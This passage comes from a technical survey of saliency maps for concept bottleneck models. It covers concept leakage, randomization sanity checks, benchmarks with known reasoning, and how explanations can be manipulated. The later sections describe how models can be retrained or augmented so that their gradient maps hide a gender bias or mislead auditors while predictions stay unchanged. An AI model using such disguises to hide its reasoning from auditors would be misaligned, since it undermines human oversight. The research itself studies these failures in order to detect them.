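Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose c⁺ = (1, s) and c⁻ = (0, s), where s is a code for the species. The mixture is (p, s). If the logit is 2 times the first entry plus 5 times the second, its derivative with respect to p is 2, and a map based on the probabilities misses s. We could instead sum gradient × input over both entries, which gives 2p + 5s. This map includes the species code but attributes it to "black wing".

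A map that keeps every entry separate would show the 5s, but in a trained model the concept and the extra information are rarely in separate entries. Almudévar and colleagues found that these embeddings can contain even more information about withheld properties than an ordinary network does. The ratio was 43.2% for the embeddings and 35.0% for the ordinary network on MPI3D, and 27.2% and 19.8% on CIFAR-10. On Shapes3D, however, the embeddings had a much lower ratio than the ordinary network, 15.8% against 45.5%.

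### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, arguing that real concept lists are almost always incomplete. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, an independent model reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed activations reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. He considers it unreasonable to give up so much accuracy for a purer explanation.

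He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the representation must contain the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts, and the information from each named concept must stay in the part that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that measures the label error after every concept is set to its true value. Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues have since proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that closely meeting the conditions does not guarantee that corrections help.

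To compare how the two models use their concepts, he ranked the weights of their linear label predictors, including those on the hybrid's 500 unnamed activations. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's top five inputs for a species were also in the independent model's top five. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. This difference was visible because the ranking included the side path. If he had ranked only the 22 concepts, they would have filled all five places in both hybrids.

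However, a top-five list can miss many small inputs that together contribute a lot. If five concepts each add 1 to a logit and 500 activations each add 0.02, the activations contribute 10 in total and the concepts 5. The hybrid's extra 26 points of accuracy must come from something other than better concept predictions, so the side path, or leakage in the concept values, probably matters more than the ranking suggests. Adding up the scores across the whole side path would test this better than checking whether its activations appear in the top five.

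Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that a partial explanation can be useful, and that with an incomplete concept list even a model without leakage cannot explain everything. The second point is true of the correct label, but less so of the model's prediction. If a label predictor's only inputs are correctly detected concepts, they fully account for its output, even when that output is wrong.

Where the extra information is stored also matters. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. If the model picks up signs of spread and stores them in a separate activation, a map can show that something unnamed affected the recommendation. If it stores them in the value for tumour grade, the map shows only "tumour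 grade", and a doctor would have no reason to suspect anything else.

### Closing the leak, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to use *hard* concepts, rounding each value to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, so that 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. Parisini and colleagues state that, by definition, hard models cannot leak, which seems to contradict the finding of Mahinpei and colleagues. This may be partly because Parisini and colleagues use "hard" only for models with independent training.

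Rounded values can still carry extra information through their errors. Suppose an encoder wrongly predicts a hooked bill for every goldfinch. A label predictor trained on these rounded predictions can learn that a predicted hooked bill indicates a goldfinch, while one trained on the true concepts will make more mistakes because it can't learn this pattern.

Hard concepts reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Almudévar and colleagues tested an autoregressive version of the hard model, which predicts the concepts one after another. It reached 75.5% on CUB, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary concept bottleneck model, 68.9% against 73.8% on CIFAR-10, and 29.7% against 100% on Shapes3D. At a medium setting, their own strict bottleneck lost almost no accuracy on CUB (77.4%) and reduced the ratio from 3.8% to 2.8%. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest setting only reduced the ratio from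 18.5% to 17.6%.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) instead limits how many concepts can contribute to a prediction. This makes maps shorter and makes it harder to rebuild the network's features from many meaningless concepts. But it does not limit how much information each concept value can carry, and in the knee experiment one value was enough.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes f-CBM, which keeps soft concept values but adds a penalty based on the CTL score to the training loss. In a test on news articles, the penalty reduced leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The model also replaces the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and adds up the results. These curves suit saliency maps well because a user can check each concept's saliency score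 against its whole curve.

The results are more mixed on a reduced version of CUB with 15 species. The table gives figures for a smaller and a larger version of CLIP, the image–text network these models are built on.

| Model | Accuracy | CTL score | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.3% / 95.8% | – | – |
| Independent | 66.2% / 72.3% | 0.032 / 0.025 | 0.121 / 0.081 |
| f-CBM | 79.3% / 85.3% | 0.026 / 0.045 | 0.200 / 0.273 |

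f-CBM recovers about half of the accuracy that independent training loses, but its concept predictions are less accurate, and with the larger network it leaks more than the independent model. The CTL scores may also flatter f-CBM, because its training directly minimises an estimate of the same quantity. Information spread across several concepts would escape both the penalty and the score. So would errors in the reference concepts, which in these experiments come from automatic comparisons of images and text with the concept names. If the reference value for "black wing" already contains hints about the species, the penalty treats them as part of the concept.

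## Randomization tests: does the map change when the model is scrambled?

Leakage can make a correct map misleading. A map can also be useless because the method would draw much the same one for any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. Both destroy what a network has learned and then check whether its maps change.

### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

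In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues drew a map for an image with the trained network, replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, and drew the map again. They then scrambled the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remained. In another version, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others as they were.

The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network of the same design until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps resemble those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels.

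They compared maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by their means, variances and covariance.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarse map based on gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, which produces sharp, attractive maps.

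For Integrated Gradients (IG) and gradient × input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradient is random.

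Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a model or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A map that highlights the outline of a bird may therefore provide no information about the classifier.

### Objections and revised tests

A map can stay the same after the model is scrambled because of the image rather than a fault in the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map could reasonably highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps of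 an untrained network highlighted both photographs, while maps of the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both showed this difference, so both passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that this requirement is strict enough for choosing between methods.

How much a map changes also depends on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared IG with a version that doesn't multiply by the input. On an image classifier, only the full version's maps kept their structure when they scrambled the weights, and their SSIM was about twice as high as the other version's. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentiment, both versions' maps changed quickly. They recommend comparing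 maps with and without the multiplier.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. One is that noisy maps do well on the test. They prove that, among maps whose patches do not vary in opposite directions, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for any independent random map. A method that output new random numbers each time would therefore pass with a very good score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which helps explain their good results.

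The other objection is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. Binder and colleagues write the model as g(φ(x)), where φ contains the layers that keep their trained weights and g contains the scrambled ones. If φ does not depend on a pixel, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever g is, so a correct map scores that pixel zero before and after scrambling. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) scored badly on randomization but beat plain gradients at finding the regions that most reduced the prediction when blurred. They conclude that a randomization test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

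Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. *Smooth* randomization averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and scrambles from the bottom layer up. This reduced the largest SSIM gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. *Efficient* randomization scrambles all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

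(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e and ê are the maps before and after, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. No method came out best across the networks and datasets they tried.

Neither revision suits a linear label predictor well. Smoothing doesn't change its gradient, which is the same for every noisy copy. The entropy measure doesn't depend on which concept has which score. If scrambling changed the goldfinch weights from (2, 1, −3) to (−3, 2, 1), the histogram would be identical, so the test would show no change even though the largest weight had moved from "hooked bill" to "yellow belly".

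*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses the original idea. It scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so a map with every sign reversed counts as unchanged.

### Scrambling the concept-to-label step

A concept bottleneck model has the same form as Binder and colleagues' g(φ(x)), with the concept encoder as φ and the label predictor as g. We can scramble either the label predictor or its input, and each choice can expose a different problem.

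| What we scramble | What we compare | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the label predictor | maps | little change | the method or software ignores the weights |
| Training labels | maps | little change | the map does not reflect what the predictor learned |
| All concept values, swapped between photographs | predicted labels | little change | a side path supplies the label |
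| One concept's values, swapped between photographs that share the true concept | predicted labels | large change | leakage through that concept |
| The concepts, replaced with random ones before training | accuracy | little change | accuracy does not depend on what the concepts mean |

The gradient of a linear label predictor is its list of weights, so scrambling the weights scrambles the map. The gradient therefore passes this test by construction, as Adebayo and colleagues note for linear models.

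This comparison doesn't use the concept values, so it can't detect leakage. The predictor from the last section, 100 × "black wing" + 2 × "yellow belly" − 95, separated goldfinches from crows mainly by a leaked difference in the "black wing" value (0.97 versus 0.91). Its gradient would pass the test as easily as that of a model without leakage.

Scrambling the model several times makes the test more reliable, especially when there are few concepts. Testing more photographs does not help, because they all share one gradient per species. The rank correlation of two unrelated lists of k scores has a standard deviation of 1/√(k − 1), which is about 0.09 for CUB's 112 concepts and 0.33 for the ten knee readings in OAI. A correlation of 0.5 after scrambling is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance on CUB, but could easily do so on OAI.

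Gradient × input is exactly right for the same linear predictor, but it can appear to fail the randomization test if we report only the rank correlation of absolute values across all concepts. Suppose a bird has 24 of the 112 concepts, coded as 0 or 1. The 88 absent concepts score zero whatever the weights are. If we rank by absolute value, they tie for last place in both maps, so even two unrelated sets of weights give a rank correlation of about 0.98. The expected correlation is zero if we keep the signs and draw the random weights symmetrically around zero, or if we rank only the 24 present concepts by absolute value.

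A saliency map is not quite guaranteed to pass this test on the multi-layer label predictor used for OAI. If the first layer has learned to ignore a reading, that reading's score correctly stays at zero when only the layers above are scrambled. It is therefore better to scramble the whole label predictor.

The test is most useful for checking software, if we choose carefully which weights to scramble. The LRP maps of Furby and colleagues looked as if the program had discarded negative weights. We could check this by replacing each negative weight with a different negative number. If the program had discarded them, the map would stay exactly the same. Scrambling all the weights would not reveal the problem, because the map would still change with the positive ones.

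The label-randomization test requires a model to memorise shuffled labels, which a label predictor that reads CUB's true class-level concepts cannot do. Every photograph of a species has the same concepts, so the predictor must give them all the same label. After shuffling, those photographs have many different labels, and any one label is correct for at most a few of them.

We could instead shuffle the labels of whole species, so that every goldfinch is labeled "crow" and vice versa. The retrained predictor's map for "crow" would then be roughly the old map for "goldfinch". This would confirm that the map changes with the labels, but a model with leaky concept values would also pass the test.

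In OAI, the readings differ from knee to knee, so we can shuffle the labels individually. But a small label predictor might be unable to memorise thousands of random grades and instead predict nearly the average grade for every knee. Its gradients would then be close to zero. A rank correlation wouldn't show how small the scores are, because it uses only their order.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says that a correct explanation must be sensitive to the model's weights, but that this sensitivity doesn't prove the explanation correct. It also describes a check for explanations that are part of the model itself: randomizing the explanation should change the output. In a concept bottleneck model, this means replacing each photograph's concept values with those of another photograph. If the label usually stays the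 same, it must depend on something other than the concept values. In the earlier example of a side path, the named concepts contributed only 0.6 of a logit of 5.1, so swapping their values would rarely change the label.

We can reveal leakage by taking one concept and swapping its values only between photographs in which the concept is truly present. Swapping all the concept values cannot reveal leakage, because the leaked information moves with them. Giving the goldfinch the crow's value for "black wing" changes its score from 4 to 91 + 2 − 95 = −2, and giving the crow the goldfinch's value changes its score from −4 to 97 − 95 = 2. Both predictions flip, even though both birds have black wings.

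The two values might differ for a reason unrelated to species, such as a partly hidden wing. We can check this by also swapping values among goldfinches. If only swaps between species change the labels, the values contain information about the species. This test works even though Makonnen and colleagues' leakage measure is zero in this example, because the swap holds one true concept fixed instead of all of them.

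Training a model on meaningless concepts tests whether its accuracy is evidence that the concepts mean anything. Tapli and colleagues' linear models fail this test because they classified everyday images well using random strings of letters as concepts. The saliency map doesn't reveal that the concepts are meaningless. In the earlier example with the logit 2a + b, replacing a and b with meaningless mixtures raises the top concept's share of the total weight from 67% to 75%, so the map looks slightly more decisive than the original.

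### Comparing a model with many random ones

Comparing a model's saliency map with the map from a single scrambled network doesn't show how likely the result is to arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to human emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

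The test begins with a number T that measures how good an explanation is. We calculate T for the trained network and for B copies with random weights, and then

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that random networks rarely produce an explanation this good. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 randomized copies and 0.0099 with 100.

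The experiments use *probes*, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

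A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so this finding passed the randomization test.

The paper does not apply the test to saliency maps, but suggests that T could be the correlation between attribution scores and the actual effects of interventions. For a linear label predictor, gradient × input equals the drop in the logit when we set a concept to zero. T is therefore 1 for the trained weights and for every random copy, so p is 1. The result is not significant even though the map predicts the effects of these interventions perfectly, because it would do the same for a model that had learned nothing.

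We could instead test whether the trained model relies on sensible concepts. Suppose a birder lists ten concepts that identify a goldfinch, and four of them are among the model's five most heavily weighted concepts. Random weights would put fewer than one of the ten in the top five on average, so with 100 random copies p would almost certainly be 0.0099. That would be good evidence that training had picked out the right concept names, but it would not rule out leakage through those concepts.

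### Maps that passed but did not find errors

People often want a saliency map to warn them when a prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps can do this for two networks, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They trained both on X-rays from one US hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions per network from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Both networks were ordinary image classifiers, and the maps scored pixels, not concepts.

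The Grad-CAM maps of both networks passed the weight test. With the final layer scrambled, the average rank correlation with the original maps over 200 images was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. With the last block scrambled as well, the correlations were −0.006 and 0.154.

They scored each map's plausibility by dividing the share of its attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image the chest covered. They then checked whether this score separated correct positive findings from false alarms. In the table, 0.5 means the score did no better than chance.

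| Score used to detect false alarms | DenseNet-121, training hospital | DenseNet-121, Hanoi | Transformer, training hospital | Transformer, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the map | 0.484 | 0.618 | 0.524 | 0.522 |
| Confidence of the network | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.660 | Not above 0.685 |

Confidence was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site, with values between 0.646 and 0.685.

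Adding plausibility to a detector based on confidence did not help. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site, and for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, the detector got worse by 0.023. At the training hospital, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error, but in Hanoi these predictions were more often right. Keeping the half of DenseNet-121's positive findings with the highest confidence reduced false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced them only to 50.3%.

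Chapagai and colleagues explain part of this by noting that DenseNet-121 averages its final features over the image and then applies a linear layer. The full map, before Grad-CAM removes its negative values, therefore sums to a multiple of the class score minus the bias. It rearranges the evidence behind the score and is not a separate check on it. Similarly, with a linear label predictor, gradient × input over concepts sums to the logit minus the bias, so only the way the total is divided among the concepts could reveal an error. That division can look normal when the prediction is wrong. If the encoder predicts a yellow belly for a bird that has none, "yellow belly" gets the same high score as it would for a real goldfinch.

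## Models whose reasons are known or deliberately disguised

Scrambling a model shows whether a map depends on what the model learned, but not whether the map is right. Checking that requires a model whose reasons are already known. Researchers can get one by training it on data generated so that a single part of each input determines the label, or by writing the label predictor themselves. They can also change an ordinary model's gradients while keeping its predictions almost the same, which shows how far a map can differ from what the model does.

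### Digits and decoys

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

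Two standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy on these images. Their predictions almost never changed when the researchers blanked out the pattern, so the networks were relying on the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues suspected that a network's gradient highlights the pattern because other images have a digit in that place. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top, and the gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the digit. They call the effect *feature leakage*, which is unrelated to leakage in concept values. In the original version, strokes added to the pattern might well affect the output, so highlighting it is not exactly wrong, but the gradient doesn't show which block produced the prediction.

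*Adversarial training* also removed the effect. This method trains a network on images altered, within a fixed limit, to cause as many errors as possible. The gradients of these more robust networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern, even when the digit's position varied.

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of the data. Each input has d blocks, and the label y is +1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains y times a fixed pattern plus a little noise. All the other blocks contain only noise. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width, and noise smaller than 1/(10d). Under these conditions, some maximum-margin classifier has a loss gradient of equal size on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second. That classifier's gradient therefore doesn't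 show which block in the first half contains the pattern.

Maximum-margin classifiers matter because gradient descent ends at one if it converges. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the particular classifier it describes, but a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem describes. Each input to the network was a list of ten numbers, with +1 or −1 in one of the first five positions and zeros everywhere else.

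We can reproduce both results by hand. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies these inputs perfectly, and its gradient is 1 for all five. Now replace each xᵢ in the sum with

h(xᵢ) = ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5),

which ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5. The new function is just as accurate, but its gradient is 1 for the input that contains the signal and 0 for the others. It is also more robust. If an adversary can change every input by 0.35, the limit in this experiment, the plain sum can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which flips the prediction. The new function still gives the right sign, because the signal stays above 0.5 and the other inputs stay below it.

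Gradient × input would have found the signal even for the plain sum, because the other inputs are zero. It would be less reliable on BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block contains a pattern.

A concept bottleneck model avoids part of this problem because each concept always has the same position in the input to the label predictor. But the decisive concepts can still differ between examples. One knee might be graded severe because of bone spurs and another because of joint-space narrowing. If the label predictor is linear, its gradient is the same for both knees.

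### What counts as the right answer

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, define the right answer for data like these in general terms. They split each input into a *signal* and a *distractor*. The signal predicts the label as well as the whole input does, the distractor gives no information about the label, and the signal is as small as these two conditions allow. In BlockMNIST, the digit is the signal and the pattern is the distractor.

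One method looks for the smallest part of the input that keeps the model's output nearly unchanged when the rest is replaced. According to one analysis, if the classifier is optimal and the signal contains nothing redundant, this method finds the signal exactly when the model is robust to erasing distractors. Adversarial training provides a different kind of robustness, which concerns small changes to every input.

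The definition describes the data, and a model may not use all the informative features in it. If "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" always occur together, both belong to the signal, because a distractor cannot contain information about the label. A label predictor might still give all its weight to the belly, and a correct map would then give the breast a score of zero. The problem is worse on CUB, where nearly all 112 concepts would count as signal, because any concept that differs between species gives some information about the label.

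A shortcut also counts as signal. If every photograph of a camel shows sand, sand predicts "camel", and a map that highlights the sand may describe the model correctly.

### A shortcut missing from the picture

Even when we know that a model relies on a shortcut, a saliency map may not show it if the test image doesn't contain it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows.

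For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep and so did not show that the missing square was the cause. Bacha and George found the cause by tracing the prediction back to the training data. They looked for training images whose loss gradient with respect to the network's weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the test image's. They then calculated how sensitive this similarity was to each pixel of the training image. The most influential images were sheep with the red square, and the pixel maps highlighted the square.

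The same thing can happen with concepts. Suppose the sheep logit minus the cow logit is

5 × "red square" + 0.5 × "woolly coat" − 2.

A woolly sheep without a square scores −1.5, so the model predicts a cow. Gradient × input gives 0 to the square and 0.5 to the coat. Like the Grad-CAM map, this highlights the sheep and doesn't explain the error. But the gradient for the square is 5, and Integrated Gradients (IG) gives the square −5 if the baseline has a square. A map over concepts can show a shortcut that is missing from the image because every concept has a score, even when it is absent.

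This works only if the concept list includes "red square". If it doesn't, information about the square might leak into the value for "woolly coat", and the map would show the coat as driving the prediction.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

Skirzyński and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmarks specifically for concept bottleneck models. In one of them, models sort pictures of robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. There are 7,680 different robots, and a published formula gives the probability that each is a Glorp. It starts with a score:

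- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- 8 points for pointy feet
- −3 points for knees and −2 for elbows
- −16.5 points for every robot

The probability is the logistic function of 4.2 times the total score, so a score of 0.5 gives 89% and a score of 1.5 or more gives over 99%. A model given every feature would be 99% accurate. The concept list omits elbows by design, although they affect the label.

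Researchers can change the formula, how common each robot is, and how finely the concepts divide the body parts. They can also add labelling errors, remove concept labels, lower the image resolution, or replace the images with text or tabular data. The table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with three sets of concepts, before and after a user corrects the concepts in uncertain cases. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

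| Concepts | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the formula, except elbows | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| The same, with six foot subtypes instead of "pointy feet" | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The second set, labelled automatically by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |

The second set does worse partly because 40% of the test robots have feet of a subtype not among the six. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the fall in the last row to leakage.

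In the other benchmark, models classify completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. When models could leave some boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest, the concept bottleneck model classified 79.8% of boards and an ordinary network only 2.6%.

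These benchmarks measure accuracy, the benefit of corrections, the work saved and leakage. They do not score saliency maps, but the known rules make this possible. We could compare the relative sizes of a map's scores with the points in the robot formula, as long as we also check the model's own weights. In one experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues did not allow a negative weight on "has knees", and the weight became zero during training. Accuracy during training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. A correct map of this model gives knees a score of zero, but the formula gives them −3, so scoring the map against the formula alone would count the model's error as an error in the map.

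We could test for leakage by generating pairs of robots that are identical except for their elbows, at a resolution high enough for an encoder to detect them. If the label output differed within a pair, the concept values must have carried information about the elbows, since they are the label predictor's only input. The difference between the two saliency maps would show which named concepts the change was attributed to.

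In one version of the Sudoku benchmark, we know the model's reasoning exactly because Skirzyński and colleagues set the label predictor to the product of the 27 concepts instead of training it. Swapping two different digits in one column of a valid board breaks two rows, so at least two concepts are zero. The derivative with respect to any concept is the product of the other 26, which includes at least one zero. Every gradient is therefore zero, and so is every score from gradient × input or from IG with a baseline of zero.

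IG works if we use a valid board as the baseline. If k rules are broken, each broken rule gets a score of −1/k and each satisfied rule gets zero. This is the answer a person would want, and we could measure how closely a trained label predictor's map matches it.

### Nearly the same predictions, different maps

Adding the same term to every class logit changes a gradient map of a logit without changing any probability. This does not affect gradient maps of the probabilities, but other manipulations can make those maps misleading too.

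In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon continued training three image classifiers with an extra loss that rewarded misleading saliency maps. One version moved the highlighted region to the edge of the picture. When the researchers used Grad-CAM for both training and testing, this version met their criterion for success on between 82% and 97% of 10,000 test images. Across all the manipulations, accuracy fell by around two percentage points, or by about one when a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the top five.

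Heo and colleagues checked whether one manipulated model's reasons had changed along with its map by disturbing the regions that the original map had ranked highest. This affected the manipulated model almost as much as the original, so it probably still relied on those regions. Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomization test, so passing that test does not protect a method against this kind of manipulation.

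SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. A convincing false map cost one network around ten percentage points of top-five accuracy.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, added a small second network to an unchanged language model. The second network had almost no effect on the predictions but had large gradients for words the researchers chose. The combined model matched the original's predictions 99% of the time for sentiment and 98% for whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the first word of a sentence ranked highest in the saliency maps for sentiment.

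| Map | Original model | With the second network | Also shrinking the original model's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| IG | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Wang and colleagues also hid a gender bias in this way. They trained a model to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data in which female surgeons and male physicians were rare. Gradient × input scored gender pronouns 15% above the average word in the original model and 56% below it after the manipulation. IG still scored them well above average after the manipulation, so an auditor using it could have noticed the bias.

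IG is not always this resistant. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, trained image classifiers whose saliency maps resembled the number 42 whatever the picture showed. A single model produced misleading maps with gradients, gradient × input and IG, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

Their theorem explains why this is possible. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. If they lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions, we can choose the gradient freely in the remaining D − d directions without changing any output on the surface. For any gradient map we choose, if the scores are suitably scaled, there is a model that has exactly the same outputs on the data as the original and whose gradient map differs from the chosen one by a mean squared error of at most d/D. Similar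 results hold for gradient × input and ε-LRP.

A loan model illustrates the idea. It scores applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Now add taxes as a third input, with every applicant paying exactly 0.4 × income. We can add

1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

to the score, because this is zero for everyone. For a man with an income of 1, gradient × input used to give 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. It now gives 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. Gender looks negligible, although the bank treats every applicant as before. IG with a baseline of zero gives the same false picture, because the model is linear.

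Adding the scores for income and taxes reveals the disguise, since their total is still 0.1. Anders and colleagues propose a more general remedy: removing the part of the gradient that points away from the data. Here that leaves about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both versions of the model, and gender is clearly first again. For pictures, we have to estimate the surface from examples, which took 48 hours on four graphics processors for one small image dataset.

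### Disguising a single concept

This kind of disguise is especially simple with on-or-off concepts. The goldfinch logit from earlier was 2a + b − 3c, where b is "black wing". Adding 5b(1 − b) to it never changes a prediction as long as the concepts are strictly binary, because the new term is zero at both b = 0 and b = 1. But the term's derivative, 5(1 − 2b), is +5 at b = 0 and −5 at b = 1.

The table compares the two label predictors for a bird with a yellow belly and no hooked bill.

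| Quantity for "black wing" | Original | With 5b(1 − b) added |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with a black wing | 3 | 3 |
| Logit without a black wing | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient when the wing is black | 1 | −4 |
| Gradient when the wing is not black | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient × input when the wing is black | 1 | −4 |
| IG from b = 0 to b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in logit when b goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

A black wing now looks like the strongest evidence against a goldfinch, although it still raises the logit by 1. SmoothGrad also gives −4, because the derivative changes at a constant rate and the noise is centred on b = 1. IG correctly gives 1, because 5(1 − 2b) integrates to zero between 0 and 1.

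As we saw with a · b and a² · b, IG can differ between functions that agree on every binary input, so a term with two concepts can distort its scores. The term 15ab(a − b) is zero on every binary input, but as a and b rise together from 0 to 1, it adds 5 to the IG score of a and subtracts 5 from that of b. If we add this term to the original logit, the IG map for a goldfinch with both markings changes from (2, 1, 0) to (7, −4, 0). Single-baseline SHAP still gives (2, 1, 0). IG also gives (2, 1, 0) if we change one concept at a time and hold the others fixed, because completeness makes each score equal to the effect of the change.

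The disguise is imperfect when the encoder outputs probabilities. The first term adds 0.45 to the logit at b = 0.9 and 1.25 at b = 0.5, which could change a prediction. A linear label predictor cannot contain either term, because its outputs at 0 and 1 fix its slope.

### Slopes that training leaves open

A gradient can be misleading even when nobody has deliberately disguised the model. Anders and colleagues point out that training doesn't determine how a model responds in directions in which the data never vary, so the gradient's components in those directions are essentially random. They suggest that this is one reason ordinary gradient maps look noisy.

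A flexible label predictor trained independently on binary concepts has the same freedom. It learns only from zeros and ones, so the training loss is the same whether its output rises steadily between them or follows a curve like 5b(1 − b). The slope depends on the network's design, its starting weights and any penalty on large weights. These may favour fairly simple curves, but experiments with pixels, words and loan applications cannot show how large the accidental slopes are in a typical label predictor. In sequential or joint training, the data constrain the slope more because the concept values vary continuously.

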